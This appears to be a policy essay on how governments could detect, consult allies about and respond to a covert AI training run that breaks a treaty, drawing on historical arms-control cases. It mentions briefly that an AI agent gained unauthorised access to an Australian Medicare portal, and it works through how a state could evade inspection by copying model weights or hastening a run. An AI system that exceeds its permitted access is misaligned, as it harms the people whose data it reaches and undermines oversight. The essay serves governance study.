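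Giving a named official a deadline would help if it ran from an event that the leader does not control, such as a sensor alarm or a written intelligence assessment. A sixty-day deadline would be too long for all but the larger runs. But an official under pressure can meet almost any deadline by declaring a "concern", and a leader can replace an official who refuses.

The Pressler amendment took five years to work, but it offers a better model in one respect, because aid stopped unless the president signed a claim that later evidence might disprove. An AI version could require a government to request an inspection unless a named official certified, within 48 hours of an alarm, that the alarm had an innocent explanation, although a leader could still order the official to sign.

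Any automatic step after a violation is detected should be small. At a hearing on the Pervez case, Representative James Leach warned that the Solarz amendment put so much pressure on the administration that a waiver was "virtually inevitable", and he suggested a partial cutoff of aid. A leader would find it easier to approve an inspection request than a public accusation.

Rehearsals could reveal practical obstacles early. In September 1987, about seven weeks after the arrest, the State Department was still asking Canada for permission to read the seized documents. In an AI case, investigators might need similar permission to read a foreign cloud company's records. Koch and colleagues recommend that the United States identify likely violations and decide on responses in advance, as far as possible. They acknowledge that a government may not want others to know it is preparing for cheating,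 but they think that knowing about the preparations would help deter potential cheaters. A leader could still ignore the results of a rehearsal, but would find it harder to blame a delay on surprise.

Technically trained staff would speed up an honest review but would do little to persuade an unwilling leader. ACDA's experts had a sound case within days and still lost the argument. Standards, deadlines and rehearsals might have cut the six months in the Pervez case to a few weeks, but Reagan could still have issued the waiver. Once *C* is as large as *M*, these measures shorten the time to a finding but not the response lag.

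### What would be harder with AI

Few senior officials could judge the evidence for themselves. They might have to decide whether several small training runs were parts of one large run, or whether a gap in a data center's records was due to a fault or deception. DiNanno (2026) told a Senate committee that a reorganization of the State Department had created a Bureau of Emerging Threats. The bureau might be well suited to this work, but it would need people who can read computing records, and many of them work for AI companies.

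Those companies would also hold much of the evidence. The trial exhibits in the Pervez case also included business records, such as price quotes from an American steel company, but prosecutors there could draw on a criminal investigation. A chip maker might be slow to hand over records if it could lose a large customer as a result, and an AI developer might exaggerate what it knew about a foreign competitor. A government could require companies to keep standard records and hand them over within hours, but this would give officials routine access to commercial secrets.

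The accusing government may be running similar projects itself. If its lawyers argue that linked training runs count as one, the same reading applies to its own military and companies. An accusation may also prompt a demand to inspect its secret data centers. Both possibilities increase *C*. Officials who know about the secret projects may be unable to explain their objections to colleagues who do not.

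A leader who wanted to escape the treaty's limits would have the opposite incentive, because a finding against a rival would provide a reason to leave. The American process offers some protection against a premature charge by requiring the intelligence director to agree, but the president's power to appoint and dismiss the director weakens that protection.

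## Consulting allies and sharing the evidence

A government that has settled its own position can accuse a violator, but the accusation usually won't have much effect without allies' support. Allies can check the evidence against their own satellites and agents. Sanctions hurt more when the violator's other trading partners join in. Allies also have votes in treaty bodies and on the Security Council, and their support makes it harder for the violator to dismiss the charge as a rival's invention. Winning that support can take years. NATO endorsed the American finding on the 9M729 missile almost five years after the alliance's first reported briefing on it.

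### Why allies are slow to agree

Intelligence is hard to share because it can reveal how a government obtained it. Jones (2026) points out in *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College, that each declassified report identifies a person or organisation the United States is spying on, and that target can then improve its security. American law makes the director of national intelligence responsible for coordinating relations with foreign intelligence services, and a separate directive covers the release of secrets to them.

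Partner services also follow originator control, a rule that bars them from passing on another service's secrets without that service's consent. If an assessment combines material from three countries, any of them can delay its release to a fourth.

Ifft thinks complete sharing with international bodies "cannot and should not ever happen". As a compromise, he suggests that governments point inspectors towards a suspicious site without saying how they learned of it. He admits that such a tip is less convincing than one with reasons, but inspectors would learn over time whose tips to trust.

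American tips lost much of their credibility when nobody found the weapons that the United States had alleged in Iraq in 2002 and 2003. Ifft recalls that the United States also promised UN inspectors incriminating information before the war and failed to provide it. Either it passed on only part of what it had or the information did not exist, and an ally that receives little evidence cannot tell which.

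Distrust of this kind limits what further evidence from the same government can achieve. Suppose an ally starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a violation. It also thinks there is a 30% chance that the accuser would present a convincing case even if there were no violation. However strong the case looks, the ally's estimate cannot rise above

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 27%.

If the ally's own intelligence service then obtains a report that is five times as likely to appear if the violation is real as if it is not, the ally's estimate of the probability of a violation rises to 65%. One report from its own service can therefore persuade an ally more than any number of reports from the accuser.

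### Fordow, 2006 to 2009: a secret that three governments kept

In 2006 the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to a mountain near the city of Qom. Inside the mountain, Iran was building the Fordow plant to enrich uranium, a process that can produce fuel for power stations or, if taken much further, material for bombs. Western agencies had been looking for a second enrichment plant since the first, at Natanz, was exposed in 2002. According to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* (2009), analysts considered several explanations for the activity at Qom, and some warned that the site might be a decoy.

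The USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009) reprinted the main American press reports on what followed. US officials told the Washington Post that they had learned of the plant by early 2007, and told the New York Times that the breakthrough came in spring 2009, when they saw equipment going into the tunnels. By then the American, British and French services were regularly exchanging intelligence on the site.

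Inter Press Service doubted that the United States had known so much so early. It noted that a 2007 American intelligence estimate implied there was no evidence of a secret enrichment plant. Both accounts could be true if the agencies had only a suspicion in 2006 and reached a conclusion in 2009. Officials also had a reason to stress how long they had been watching, since it made their agencies look good.

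The three governments were open about having delayed on purpose. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), one official said that early disclosure would have been "a terrible mistake", because a site at an early stage of construction could have several uses. The governments had waited until nobody could plausibly deny that the site was for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. President Obama gave a related reason, the need to make sure that the intelligence was right, which the New York Times took as an allusion to Iraq. Distrust of intelligence had made the United States more cautious, as well as the governments it needed to convince.

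From the spring of 2009, the delay was due more to diplomacy than to doubt. TIME reports that the White House saw the plant as useful leverage once Iran agreed to talks with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. European governments wanted to expose it at once, but a Western diplomat quoted in the Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* feared that the three governments would be accused of "torpedoing the process". In the summer, American leaders ordered a finished briefing by the third week of September, according to the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*.

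Four to six months therefore passed between the firm conclusion and the announcement. Preparing the case took some of that time, but much of the delay was a choice about timing.

On Monday 21 September, Iran spoke first by sending the IAEA a short letter about a new "pilot" plant. US officials believed Iran had discovered that the plant was no longer secret, though press reports disagree on whether Washington learned of Iran's discovery in late spring or early September. The letter let Iran present itself as open. Crail, in *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, quotes President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's claim that Iran had reported the plant a year earlier than the rules required and deserved appreciation for it. The IAEA held that Iran should have reported the plant when it decided to build it.

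With the briefing ready, the three governments needed only four days to respond:

- On Tuesday, IAEA officials told the Americans about the letter.
- On Wednesday, Obama told the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev. He had met China's president, Hu Jintao, earlier and had not mentioned the plant.
- On Thursday, the three intelligence services briefed the IAEA in Vienna. (The American talking points, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, say Wednesday.) Russia, China and Germany received the technical details only after that.
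- On Friday, Obama and the leaders of Britain and France made the announcement in Pittsburgh.

Germany was an ally and a partner in the talks with Iran, yet it was in the last group to get the details. The secrecy rules also changed during the week. The U.S. State Department's *Existence of a Covert Uranium Enrichment Facility in Iran* (2009), a cable to all American embassies, told diplomats to present the case orally and leave no copy. An earlier version had allowed a written note, so embassies that had already handed one over had to ask their hosts to be discreet.

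Russia quickly called on Iran to cooperate, and China issued a milder warning. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009) records that inspectors visited the Fordow plant a month later and found construction well advanced. But the case is a poor test of whether other governments would have believed the intelligence alone, because Iran had already admitted the plant existed.

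The three governments had time to wait because they did not expect Iran to be able to enrich uranium at Fordow before 2010. A covert AI training run would rarely leave that much time. As with Fordow, the purpose of an AI data center is unclear during construction. But once the chips are running, a government that waits for undeniable proof of their purpose might not announce the violation until after the run has ended. A rule against undeclared chips, like the one in MIRI's draft, would let the government go to its allies sooner.

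### Ukraine, 2021 to 2022: faster sharing, slower belief

The United States shared its evidence much faster when Russia prepared to invade Ukraine. Jones dates the decisive briefing of President Biden to mid-October 2021. The briefing drew on intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images, and described an attack on several fronts, including a move on Kyiv. About two weeks later, Biden shared some of the intelligence with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy at a summit in Rome on 30 and 31 October.

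The Biden administration then also released declassified intelligence to the public, hoping to deter Russia, unite the allies and discredit Russian pretexts for war before Russia could use them. Biden personally decided what to release, which helped overcome the intelligence agencies' usual caution. The United States had been building intelligence partnerships for years. Jones describes an earlier agreement by the CIA, Britain's MI6, the Dutch service and Ukrainian military intelligence to pool what they knew about Russia.

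Of the leaders Biden briefed in Rome, only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In November, a European diplomat quoted by War on the Rocks still said, "We don't see that there is intention on Putin's part so far." NBC Bay Area reports that memories of Iraq made some allies sceptical, and that France and Germany blocked early crisis planning at NATO until December, although they appeared to have similar military intelligence. According to the news site Hvylya's *Eight Hours Before the Invasion, Germany's Spy Chief Flew Into Kyiv*, German assessments rejected the possibility of a full-scale invasion until the missiles landed, and Polish intelligence had to help get the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service out of Ukraine.

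Releasing evidence faster had cut the accuser's part of the delay to two weeks, but some allies remained unconvinced for almost four months, until Russia attacked on 24 February 2022. Their doubts lasted longer than the 90 days xAI took to train Grok 3.

The disclosures did not prevent the invasion. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* credits them with countering Russian disinformation and warning allies, but cautions against exaggerating their importance. Jones doubts that public disclosure on this scale will become normal, though he expects governments to keep using it.

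The case also differs from a treaty violation in ways that affect its lessons. The allies could see the Russian troops and disagreed mainly about what President Putin intended to do with them. In a dispute over undeclared AI chips, they would have less need to judge intent, but the evidence would be harder to see. Commercial satellites can photograph an army on a border but not the contents of a data center. A training run, unlike an invasion, can also end without any outward sign that would settle the argument.

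### What could shorten consultation over AI

A government would probably save the most time by consulting allies while its analysts are still confirming the evidence. The American, British and French services did this with Fordow, which is one reason they needed only four days to respond once Iran's letter arrived. Consulting early also increases the risk of leaks. Iran learned that the three governments knew about Fordow, although nobody has publicly explained how. Services that work closely together may also make the same mistake, or count one source three times. Each could guard against this by recording its own estimate before seeing the others'.

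A joint assessment cell would make such cooperation permanent. Analysts from several countries would work in one place, with security clearances and release rules agreed in advance, so assembling a briefing would not take a summer. But the United States would be very unlikely to share its intelligence on China with Chinese analysts, so the cell would probably consist of one side's allies and do little to convince anyone else.

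A shared technical body could be more persuasive, because its evidence would belong to all the parties and no single intelligence service could block its release. Ifft points to the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which will have 337 facilities when complete. Its data center in Vienna analyzes results for members that lack their own experts. A technical body for an AI treaty could do the same with power readings and chip records from declared sites.

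Giving an international inspection body intelligence from national agencies might not save time. From 2005, Western agencies supplied the IAEA with material on alleged Iranian weapons studies. Crail reports that in September 2009 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, was still asking whether the material was authentic, and said he would underline the "if" three times. Inspectors could settle the basic facts about the Fordow enrichment plant within weeks because they could visit it.

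Governments could also agree in advance on formats for releasing evidence. A standard file on a suspected AI site might give its location, satellite images, estimated power supply and the number of missing chips that might be there. A shared format could save days of drafting and clearance, and allies would know what to expect and could begin checking at once. Some evidence would still be too dangerous to release. If only 100 people know about a hidden data center, even revealing its location might help the violator find a whistleblower among them.

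These measures would mainly speed up the accuser. To believe the charge sooner, allies would need evidence they could check themselves and people able to check it.

### The states that control chips

For AI, the most useful allies may be those whose companies make the hardware. An essay by MIRI's technical governance team, which advocates halting superintelligence development, describes how few places are involved in making the hardware.

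| Place | What its companies supply | What its government could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Designs for most AI chips, mainly from Nvidia; some of the specialised memory, from Micron | Sales records; limits on exports |
| Taiwan | Almost all of the finished processors, from TSMC | Production counts; a halt to deliveries |
| Netherlands | All of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, from ASML | Records of machines sold; a halt to new sales |
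| South Korea | Much of the specialised memory, from SK Hynix and Samsung | Delivery records; a halt to deliveries |

These governments could help confirm a violation as well as respond to it. If an accuser suspects that 10,000 chips have gone missing, it might find out faster from Taiwanese production counts and American sales records than from another satellite image. An agreement could require companies to keep these records ready, though the companies would have to trust other governments with commercial secrets.

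A small group of countries could stop supplies without waiting for a wider vote. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all took part, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make the most advanced AI chips. American officials similarly noted in 2009 that the United States and like-minded countries could impose their own penalties on Iran without the Security Council.

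But stopping supplies doesn't remove the chips a violator already has. If 1% of chips fail each year, a cluster of 10,000 would lose about eight during a 29-day training run. A cutoff could stop the violator from expanding its cluster or slow a project lasting several years. To end the current run, the group would need the violator's consent or a way to act against the site.

Much also depends on who the violator is. The United States and China could do a great deal together against a third country. If China were the violator, the four suppliers could cut it off from their products, but China is trying to build every part of the supply chain itself. If the United States were the violator, Taiwan and South Korea would have to act against the country they rely on for their defence. China also claims Taiwan as its territory and might object to Taiwan having a formal role.

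The suppliers may also disagree about whether responding to the violation is worth the cost. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares a halt on superintelligence to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, but it predicts that the views of other states and large technology companies will range from support to outright hostility. A supplier that doubts the danger would see a response mainly as lost sales.

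The four could agree beforehand to pause new deliveries for a few weeks after a credible alarm, and to share the losses if the alarm turns out to be false. A pause is easy to reverse, so it would not require the near-certainty that a public accusation does. It would still hurt innocent customers, and the suspected state might claim that its rivals were trying to hold it back.

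## Confronting the violator

Once a government has persuaded its allies, or decided to go on without them, it can put the charge to the suspected violator. It may hope for access to the site, a halt to the activity, or an explanation that clears the matter up. If it gets none of these, having a record of the request still helps it seek support for sanctions or justify leaving the treaty later.

Asking the other party about a suspected violation is often enough to resolve it. Podvig and Woolf write that most of the issues American and Russian officials have raised in their treaty commissions were fairly technical, and that an explanation or a change in procedure could settle them.

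The drawback of confrontation is that the accused learns what the accuser knows, and may guess how the accuser found out. It can then deny the charge, hide the evidence, hurry to finish, or leave the agreement. How much harm this does depends on the violation, since a government can copy a computer file within minutes but can't hide a half-built radar the size of an office tower.

### Krasnoyarsk, 1983 to 1989: six years of the same demand

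The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, so that they would be little use for guiding interceptors in a nationwide missile defence. It did not restrict radars that track objects in space. In July 1983 an American satellite detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to Koch and colleagues, it was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. The taller of its two buildings eventually reached about 80 metres.

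The United States raised the issue of the radar within months in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides discussed the treaty. The Soviet delegates replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and that nobody could judge whether it complied with the treaty before it began operating. The second argument would have allowed the Soviet Union to finish the radar before having to discuss it.

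Some officials in Moscow knew the charge was right. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. The Soviet government did not say so publicly for almost three more years. The National Security Archive has published a translation of the note.

In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of the US Congress see the site. Hoffman (2010) recounts in *The Glasnost tours* that the group took more than 1,000 photographs and an hour of video without interference. After four hours there, the visitors concluded that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time" (Los Angeles Times, 1987), because they thought construction was at too early a stage. Koch and colleagues reject this reading because the treaty's negotiators wanted to catch such radars during construction,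 which takes five to seven years.

The visitors also found the radar badly suited to tracking objects in space, which undermined the Soviet explanation, and to guiding interceptors, which undermined the more alarming American theory. The visit clarified what the radar could do, but the two governments still disagreed about what should happen to it.

The Soviet Union made a series of offers, most of which appear in the account by Koch and colleagues:

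| Date | Soviet offer | American answer |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | Stop building if the United States stopped work on its radars in Greenland and Britain | Refused; it said it was only modernising radars that the treaty permitted |
| October 1987 | Suspend construction for a year | Refused as a settlement; only dismantlement would do |
| 1988 | Remove the equipment if both sides pledged to stay in the ABM Treaty | Refused; the buildings would have remained |
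| September 1988 | Turn the site into an international space centre | Refused |
| September 1989 | Dismantle the radar without conditions | Accepted |

Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint about the American radars had some technical merit, but Moscow never got the United States to drop its own charge in exchange for the Soviets dropping theirs.

By late 1987 Soviet leaders were already discussing how to bargain over the radar. On 21 November the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and five other senior officials signed a memo, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive). They proposed a moratorium in return for American concessions and, as a last resort, removal of the equipment in exchange for a ten-year American pledge not to leave the treaty. By holding out for almost two more years, the United States got the whole radar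 dismantled without giving that pledge.

Holding out had few drawbacks, because construction had apparently stopped. Mikhail Gorbachev told the US secretary of state, George Shultz, on 23 October 1987 that there would be a one-year moratorium. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* dates the halt to October 1988, but an earlier article in the newspaper, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, had already reported that work had stopped. If the 1987 date is right, the halt came four years and three months after detection. The promise to dismantle came six years and two months after detection, and demolition was still incomplete in February 1993, when five of the receiver building's 19 storeys remained.

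American pressure was less consistent than the demand. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance with existing agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty. In July 1988 the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed declaring a material breach. The administration did tell the Soviets that it would sign no agreement on long-range weapons until the radar dispute was resolved. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes this policy.

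This mattered because Gorbachev wanted that agreement. Stefanovich stresses another motive, the fear that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty and be free to build the nationwide missile defence Reagan had proposed. Either way, the Soviet Union valued continued arms control more than the radar. In October 1989 Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet legislature and claimed that the leadership had needed four years to learn the truth. Hoffman calls this dubious, since Shevardnadze had signed the memo two years earlier.

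### North Korea, October 2002: a collapse in three months

The United States moved much faster with North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* explains that under the Agreed Framework of 1994, the United States promised North Korea two reactors of a type less useful for making weapons, and heavy fuel oil until the reactors were running, in return for a freeze on its plutonium program. In the summer of 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment.

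James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, took the charge to Pyongyang on 3 October. He later said that the North Koreans admitted to the programme the next day, though North Korea has repeatedly denied making that admission. Kerr's *North Korea Chronology* gives the dates of what followed.

| Date | Event | Days since the reported admission |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2002 | The United States makes the admission public | 12 |
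| 14 November | The consortium supplying the fuel oil suspends deliveries | 41 |
| 12 December | North Korea says it is restarting its frozen reactor | 69 |
| 22–24 December | North Korea cuts the inspectors' seals and disrupts their cameras | 79–81 |
| 31 December | The inspectors leave on North Korea's orders | 88 |
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces that it is leaving the NPT the next day | 98 |
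| 27 February | US officials confirm that the reactor is running | 146 |
| 23–25 April | North Korea says it has nuclear weapons and has extracted the plutonium from its stored fuel | 201–203 |

The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea argued that it had served all but one day of that notice in 1993, when it announced a withdrawal and then suspended it.

The confrontation worsened the danger from plutonium, which was much closer to use than enriched uranium. The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that the enrichment plant was still under construction and might be fully operational by the middle of the decade. The frozen reactor could make enough plutonium for about one bomb a year, and the stored fuel rods held enough for several more.

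It is less clear that speed was the mistake. North Korea had complained for years about delays to the promised reactors and may have wanted a way out of the deal. *Did North Korea Cheat* presents the expulsion of the inspectors as retaliation for the oil cut-off, which came six weeks after Kelly's visit. Even a week after the cut-off, North Korea seemed to leave room to save the agreement. It said the agreement had collapsed, but the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea Says Nuclear Pact With U.S. Has Fallen Apart* noted that North Korea also called a non-aggression pact the only realistic solution and announced no plans to restart its weapons programme.

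The United States and its partners would resume oil shipments only if North Korea acted first. Pollack (2003) writes in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* that the United States and North Korea had both walked away from their commitments by the end of the year. Washington's bigger failure was probably accusing North Korea and stopping the oil without a plan to keep the plutonium frozen. It had perhaps two years to prepare one before the enrichment plant could produce much. But waiting would have meant sending oil to a government it believed was cheating, which any administration would find hard to defend at home.

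Going public also caused diplomatic friction with Russia, whose help the United States would soon need. According to the Acronym Institute, Georgy Mamedov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, complained that the Americans had waited two weeks after confidential talks and then dropped an "information bombshell".

North Korea reportedly admitted its violation within a day of Washington confronting it, whereas the Soviet Union took six years to admit its own, but the quick admission did not lead to a halt. Patience worked at Krasnoyarsk because an unfinished radar was useless and the Soviet Union had a strong reason to stay in the treaty. North Korea had much less to lose by leaving, and leaving let it pursue a programme more dangerous than the one it had hidden. Patience failed with the 9M729 because Russia used the years of talks to finish and deploy the missile. The outcome seems to depend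 more on what the accused state has to lose, and what it can finish in the meantime, than on how quickly it is accused.

### Warning a government in the middle of a training run

No government has ever confronted another over a covert training run. What follows is reasoning from how training works, not evidence from cases.

A warning could give the violator time to save the model by copying it elsewhere. By a common rule of thumb for sizing language models, a training run of 10^24 FLOP suits a model with about 90 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 180 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 25 minutes. To resume training at another site, the violator would also need some of the training program's working data. The weights and this data together might be seven times the size of the weights alone and take about three hours to send.

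Speeding up a training run is also easier than speeding up the building of a radar. If a run on 1,000 H100s has 19 days left and the violator adds another 1,000, the run can finish in nine and a half days. Even a request for clarification might give the violator enough time to finish. MIRI's draft allows five days to answer one, and 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days.

The North Korean case suggests a worse outcome. A state might hide 1,000 chips while 100,000 sit in declared data centers under inspection. If an accusation leads it to leave the agreement, it can use the declared chips too, which cuts the time for a run of 10^24 FLOP from 29 days to about seven hours. Before confronting such a state, the accuser would need to know how the declared chips would stay under inspection. Shared monitoring equipment might help, but a government that has left the agreement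 can switch it off.

The accuser can limit the harm by requesting access at the same time as it makes the charge. MIRI's draft requires parties to admit inspectors within 24 hours once its council approves an inspection. Under a rule like that, the accused has a day to react instead of weeks. The accuser could also name a building without saying how it found it, as long as it gave enough detail for both sides to discuss the same facts.

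Keeping quiet is sometimes better. If the run will take nine months and has just begun, a few more weeks of watching might reveal who is involved and where else they have chips. But if it might end within days, waiting for a better case means giving up any chance of stopping it.

### An interim halt as the first demand

A government accused of a covert training run could stop it and continue later. Developers save copies of a model during training so that they can restart after a fault. If they save one every hour, a pause loses at most an hour of work. The main cost is idle hardware. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 1,000 H100s idle for two weeks would cost about $670,000. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a main training phase also suggests that a large developer can tolerate a delay, though Anthropic chose that delay.

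An interim halt should be easier to grant than the demolition of a radar. The accused state need not admit anything, and if the charge turns out to be false, it can resume the activity having lost little. As with an inspection request, the accuser can ask for a halt on weaker evidence than it would want for a public accusation.

A halt would also give inspectors more time. Suppose a training run takes 29 days, the first signal comes on day 10, and inspectors cannot finish their work until day 40. Without a halt, they finish 11 days after the run ends. If the accused stops on day 12, the last 17 days of training remain undone for as long as the halt lasts. In the timing condition, a halt that begins before the run ends adds its length to *B*.

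What the violator keeps after a halt depends on the size of the training run. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s takes 29 days, but it passes a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on the third day. By day 12, the violator has a model trained with four times the permitted compute. A halt would therefore have to cover saved copies of the model as well as the chips, and inspectors could never be certain that they had found every copy.

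Krasnoyarsk gives the idea some support. The Soviet Union offered to stop construction four years before it agreed to demolish the radar, and apparently did stop two years before it agreed. The United States was right not to treat a pause as a settlement, but it could have welcomed one as a first step while still demanding dismantlement. The comparison is limited, though, because the first offer was conditional and came only after two years of argument, and because satellites could show whether construction had stopped but can't show whether a computer is training a model.

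Power readings would show whether a declared data center had halted work. A government that agreed to a halt at a hidden one would be admitting that the site existed. The accuser might avoid this problem by asking the government to cut power to a particular building, without requiring it to explain what the building was for, and then checking whether the building gave off less heat. The violator could still move the chips and continue elsewhere, so a halt without an early inspection would mostly benefit a violator that had prepared well.

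A refusal would be evidence of a violation, but not proof. Suppose guilty states refuse 80% of the time, and innocent states refuse 40% of the time because they have secrets to protect or do not want to set a precedent. If the accuser thought a violation was 36% likely, as after the single report in the earlier example, a refusal would raise its estimate to 53%. That might justify consulting more allies, but it would hardly justify sanctions.

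Rivals could also abuse the procedure. Ten demands a year, each for a two-week halt, would stop a lawful project for 20 weeks. The parties could limit the number of demands, let each halt expire unless inspectors find something, or require the accuser to pause its own comparable training for the same period. The last rule would discourage frivolous demands but might also discourage honest ones. The Soviet Union proposed a mutual freeze of this kind in 1985, and the United States turned it down.

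### Which channels exist

Arms control treaties usually set up a commission where the parties can raise demands with a suspected violator, such as the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission. A commission for AI would need to be able to meet within hours. None exists, because there is no AI treaty.

The nearest thing to a channel for confronting a violator is a planned incident channel between the United States and China. On 25 September 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China confirmed the plan the next day but used "AI" instead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that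 the American announcement didn't specify a starting date, which incidents would count or what each side would share. On 12 November the two governments were still developing the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to deal mainly with accidents and attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution cited an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Neither example resembles a secret training run, because both governments usually want the same thing after an accident, while a violator wants to keep the other side from finding out.

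The channel could still be useful in a confrontation. If the two governments' technical staff already know each other, a request for a halt could reach someone who understands it the same day it is sent. But a government that received accusations through the channel might become less willing to report its own accidents there, so the governments might do better to keep a separate line for compliance questions.

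Triolo added that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. A recent Australian case, unrelated to any treaty, shows how long a report can take even without a hostile government obstructing it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The incident came to light in August, and the report followed on 10 September, between 72 and 101 days after the access, depending on the day in June, and at least ten days after the discovery. In 72 days, 1,000 H100s could complete two consecutive training runs of 10^24 FLOP with two weeks to spare.

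## Acting through international institutions

If a suspected violator will not explain itself or admit inspectors, the accuser can take the case to the body that oversees the treaty, and from there to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can require every UN member to impose sanctions. But a case can take years to reach the Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

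A suspected nuclear violation passes through several levels of the IAEA before it can reach the Security Council. Inspectors and analysts in the agency's secretariat question the suspected state, visit the sites they can reach and report to the director general, who passes their findings to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board may find that the state has broken its safeguards agreement, which lets the agency check that nuclear material isn't going into weapons. The agency's statute then requires the Board to report the state to the Security Council, but it sets no deadline for doing so.

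| | Iran | Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Site exposed or destroyed | August 2002: an opposition group exposes the Natanz enrichment plant | September 2007: Israel destroys a reactor |
| Board finds non-compliance | September 2005 | June 2011 |
| Board reports the case to the Council | February 2006 | June 2011 |
| Council action | July 2006: demands a halt to enrichment; December 2006: first sanctions | None |
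| Time from exposure or destruction to the finding | 3 years 1 month | 3 years 9 months |
| Time from exposure or destruction to sanctions | 4 years 4 months | No sanctions |

The Syrian figure slightly overstates the agency's own delay, because the United States did not publish its evidence until April 2008. The wait also mattered less in Syria, where the reactor no longer existed, than in Iran, which could keep building.

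Much of the time before a finding goes into requests for clarification. A partial answer gives inspectors something new to check and gives Board members who are reluctant to vote a reason to wait for the next report. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) quotes Director General Rafael Grossi telling the Council in October that the IAEA's questions to Iran had been outstanding "for more than five years".

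The Board's meeting schedule adds to the delay. The Board normally meets five times a year, with about three months between its June and September meetings. In that time, 1,000 H100s could complete three consecutive runs of 10^24 FLOP. But the Board can call special sessions, so the schedule is an obstacle mainly when members don't consider the matter urgent.

International institutions are often slow to act, partly because they prefer consensus. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) Board of Governors can decide by majority vote, but its members usually try to agree first, and a government that is sure of winning may still wait for a bigger majority. On 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, as Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* reports. The Jerusalem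 Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* dates the finding of non-compliance to 12 June 2025, almost 15 months earlier. The same step took just over four months in 2005–06. Procedure doesn't explain all of the difference, because Israel attacked Iran the day after the 2025 finding, and the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of that month.

Once a case reaches the Council, its members can discuss it fairly easily. Grossi spoke there 48 days after the referral. Russia and China voted against putting the subject on the agenda, but the veto does not apply to procedural decisions, and they lost by 11 votes to two, with two abstentions. In September the Council had divided the same way over a draft resolution about monitoring sanctions on Iran, but that draft failed because it was a matter of substance, so the Russian and Chinese votes were vetoes.

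Even when the Council agrees on sanctions, they take time to work. Governments have to write them into national law, banks and shipping companies have to obey them, and the losses have to mount until the target changes its policy. The *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, dates the first sanctions resolution on Iran, number 1737, to 23 December 2006. Iran accepted wide-ranging limits on its nuclear programme in July 2015, more than eight years later, after it had finished the Fordow plant. The UN measures were only part of the pressure, since American and European sanctions on oil and banking caused much of the economic damage.

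Sanctions would have almost no effect on a government before it finished a 29-day training run. The prospect of sanctions could still deter it from starting the run, or the sanctions themselves could reduce what it gained from the model afterwards.

### How snapback reversed the veto

The 2015 agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), lifted the UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If Iran cheated, the Western governments that negotiated the agreement would need to restore the sanctions through a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

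The negotiators solved this with snapback, a rule by which sanctions return automatically unless a body votes to keep them lifted. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, put the rule into effect. It worked in four steps:

1. A participant with a complaint could take it to a joint commission of the parties. Security Council Report (2025) gives this dispute procedure a maximum of 35 days.
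2. If the complaint remained unresolved, any participating state could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", which started a 30-day clock.
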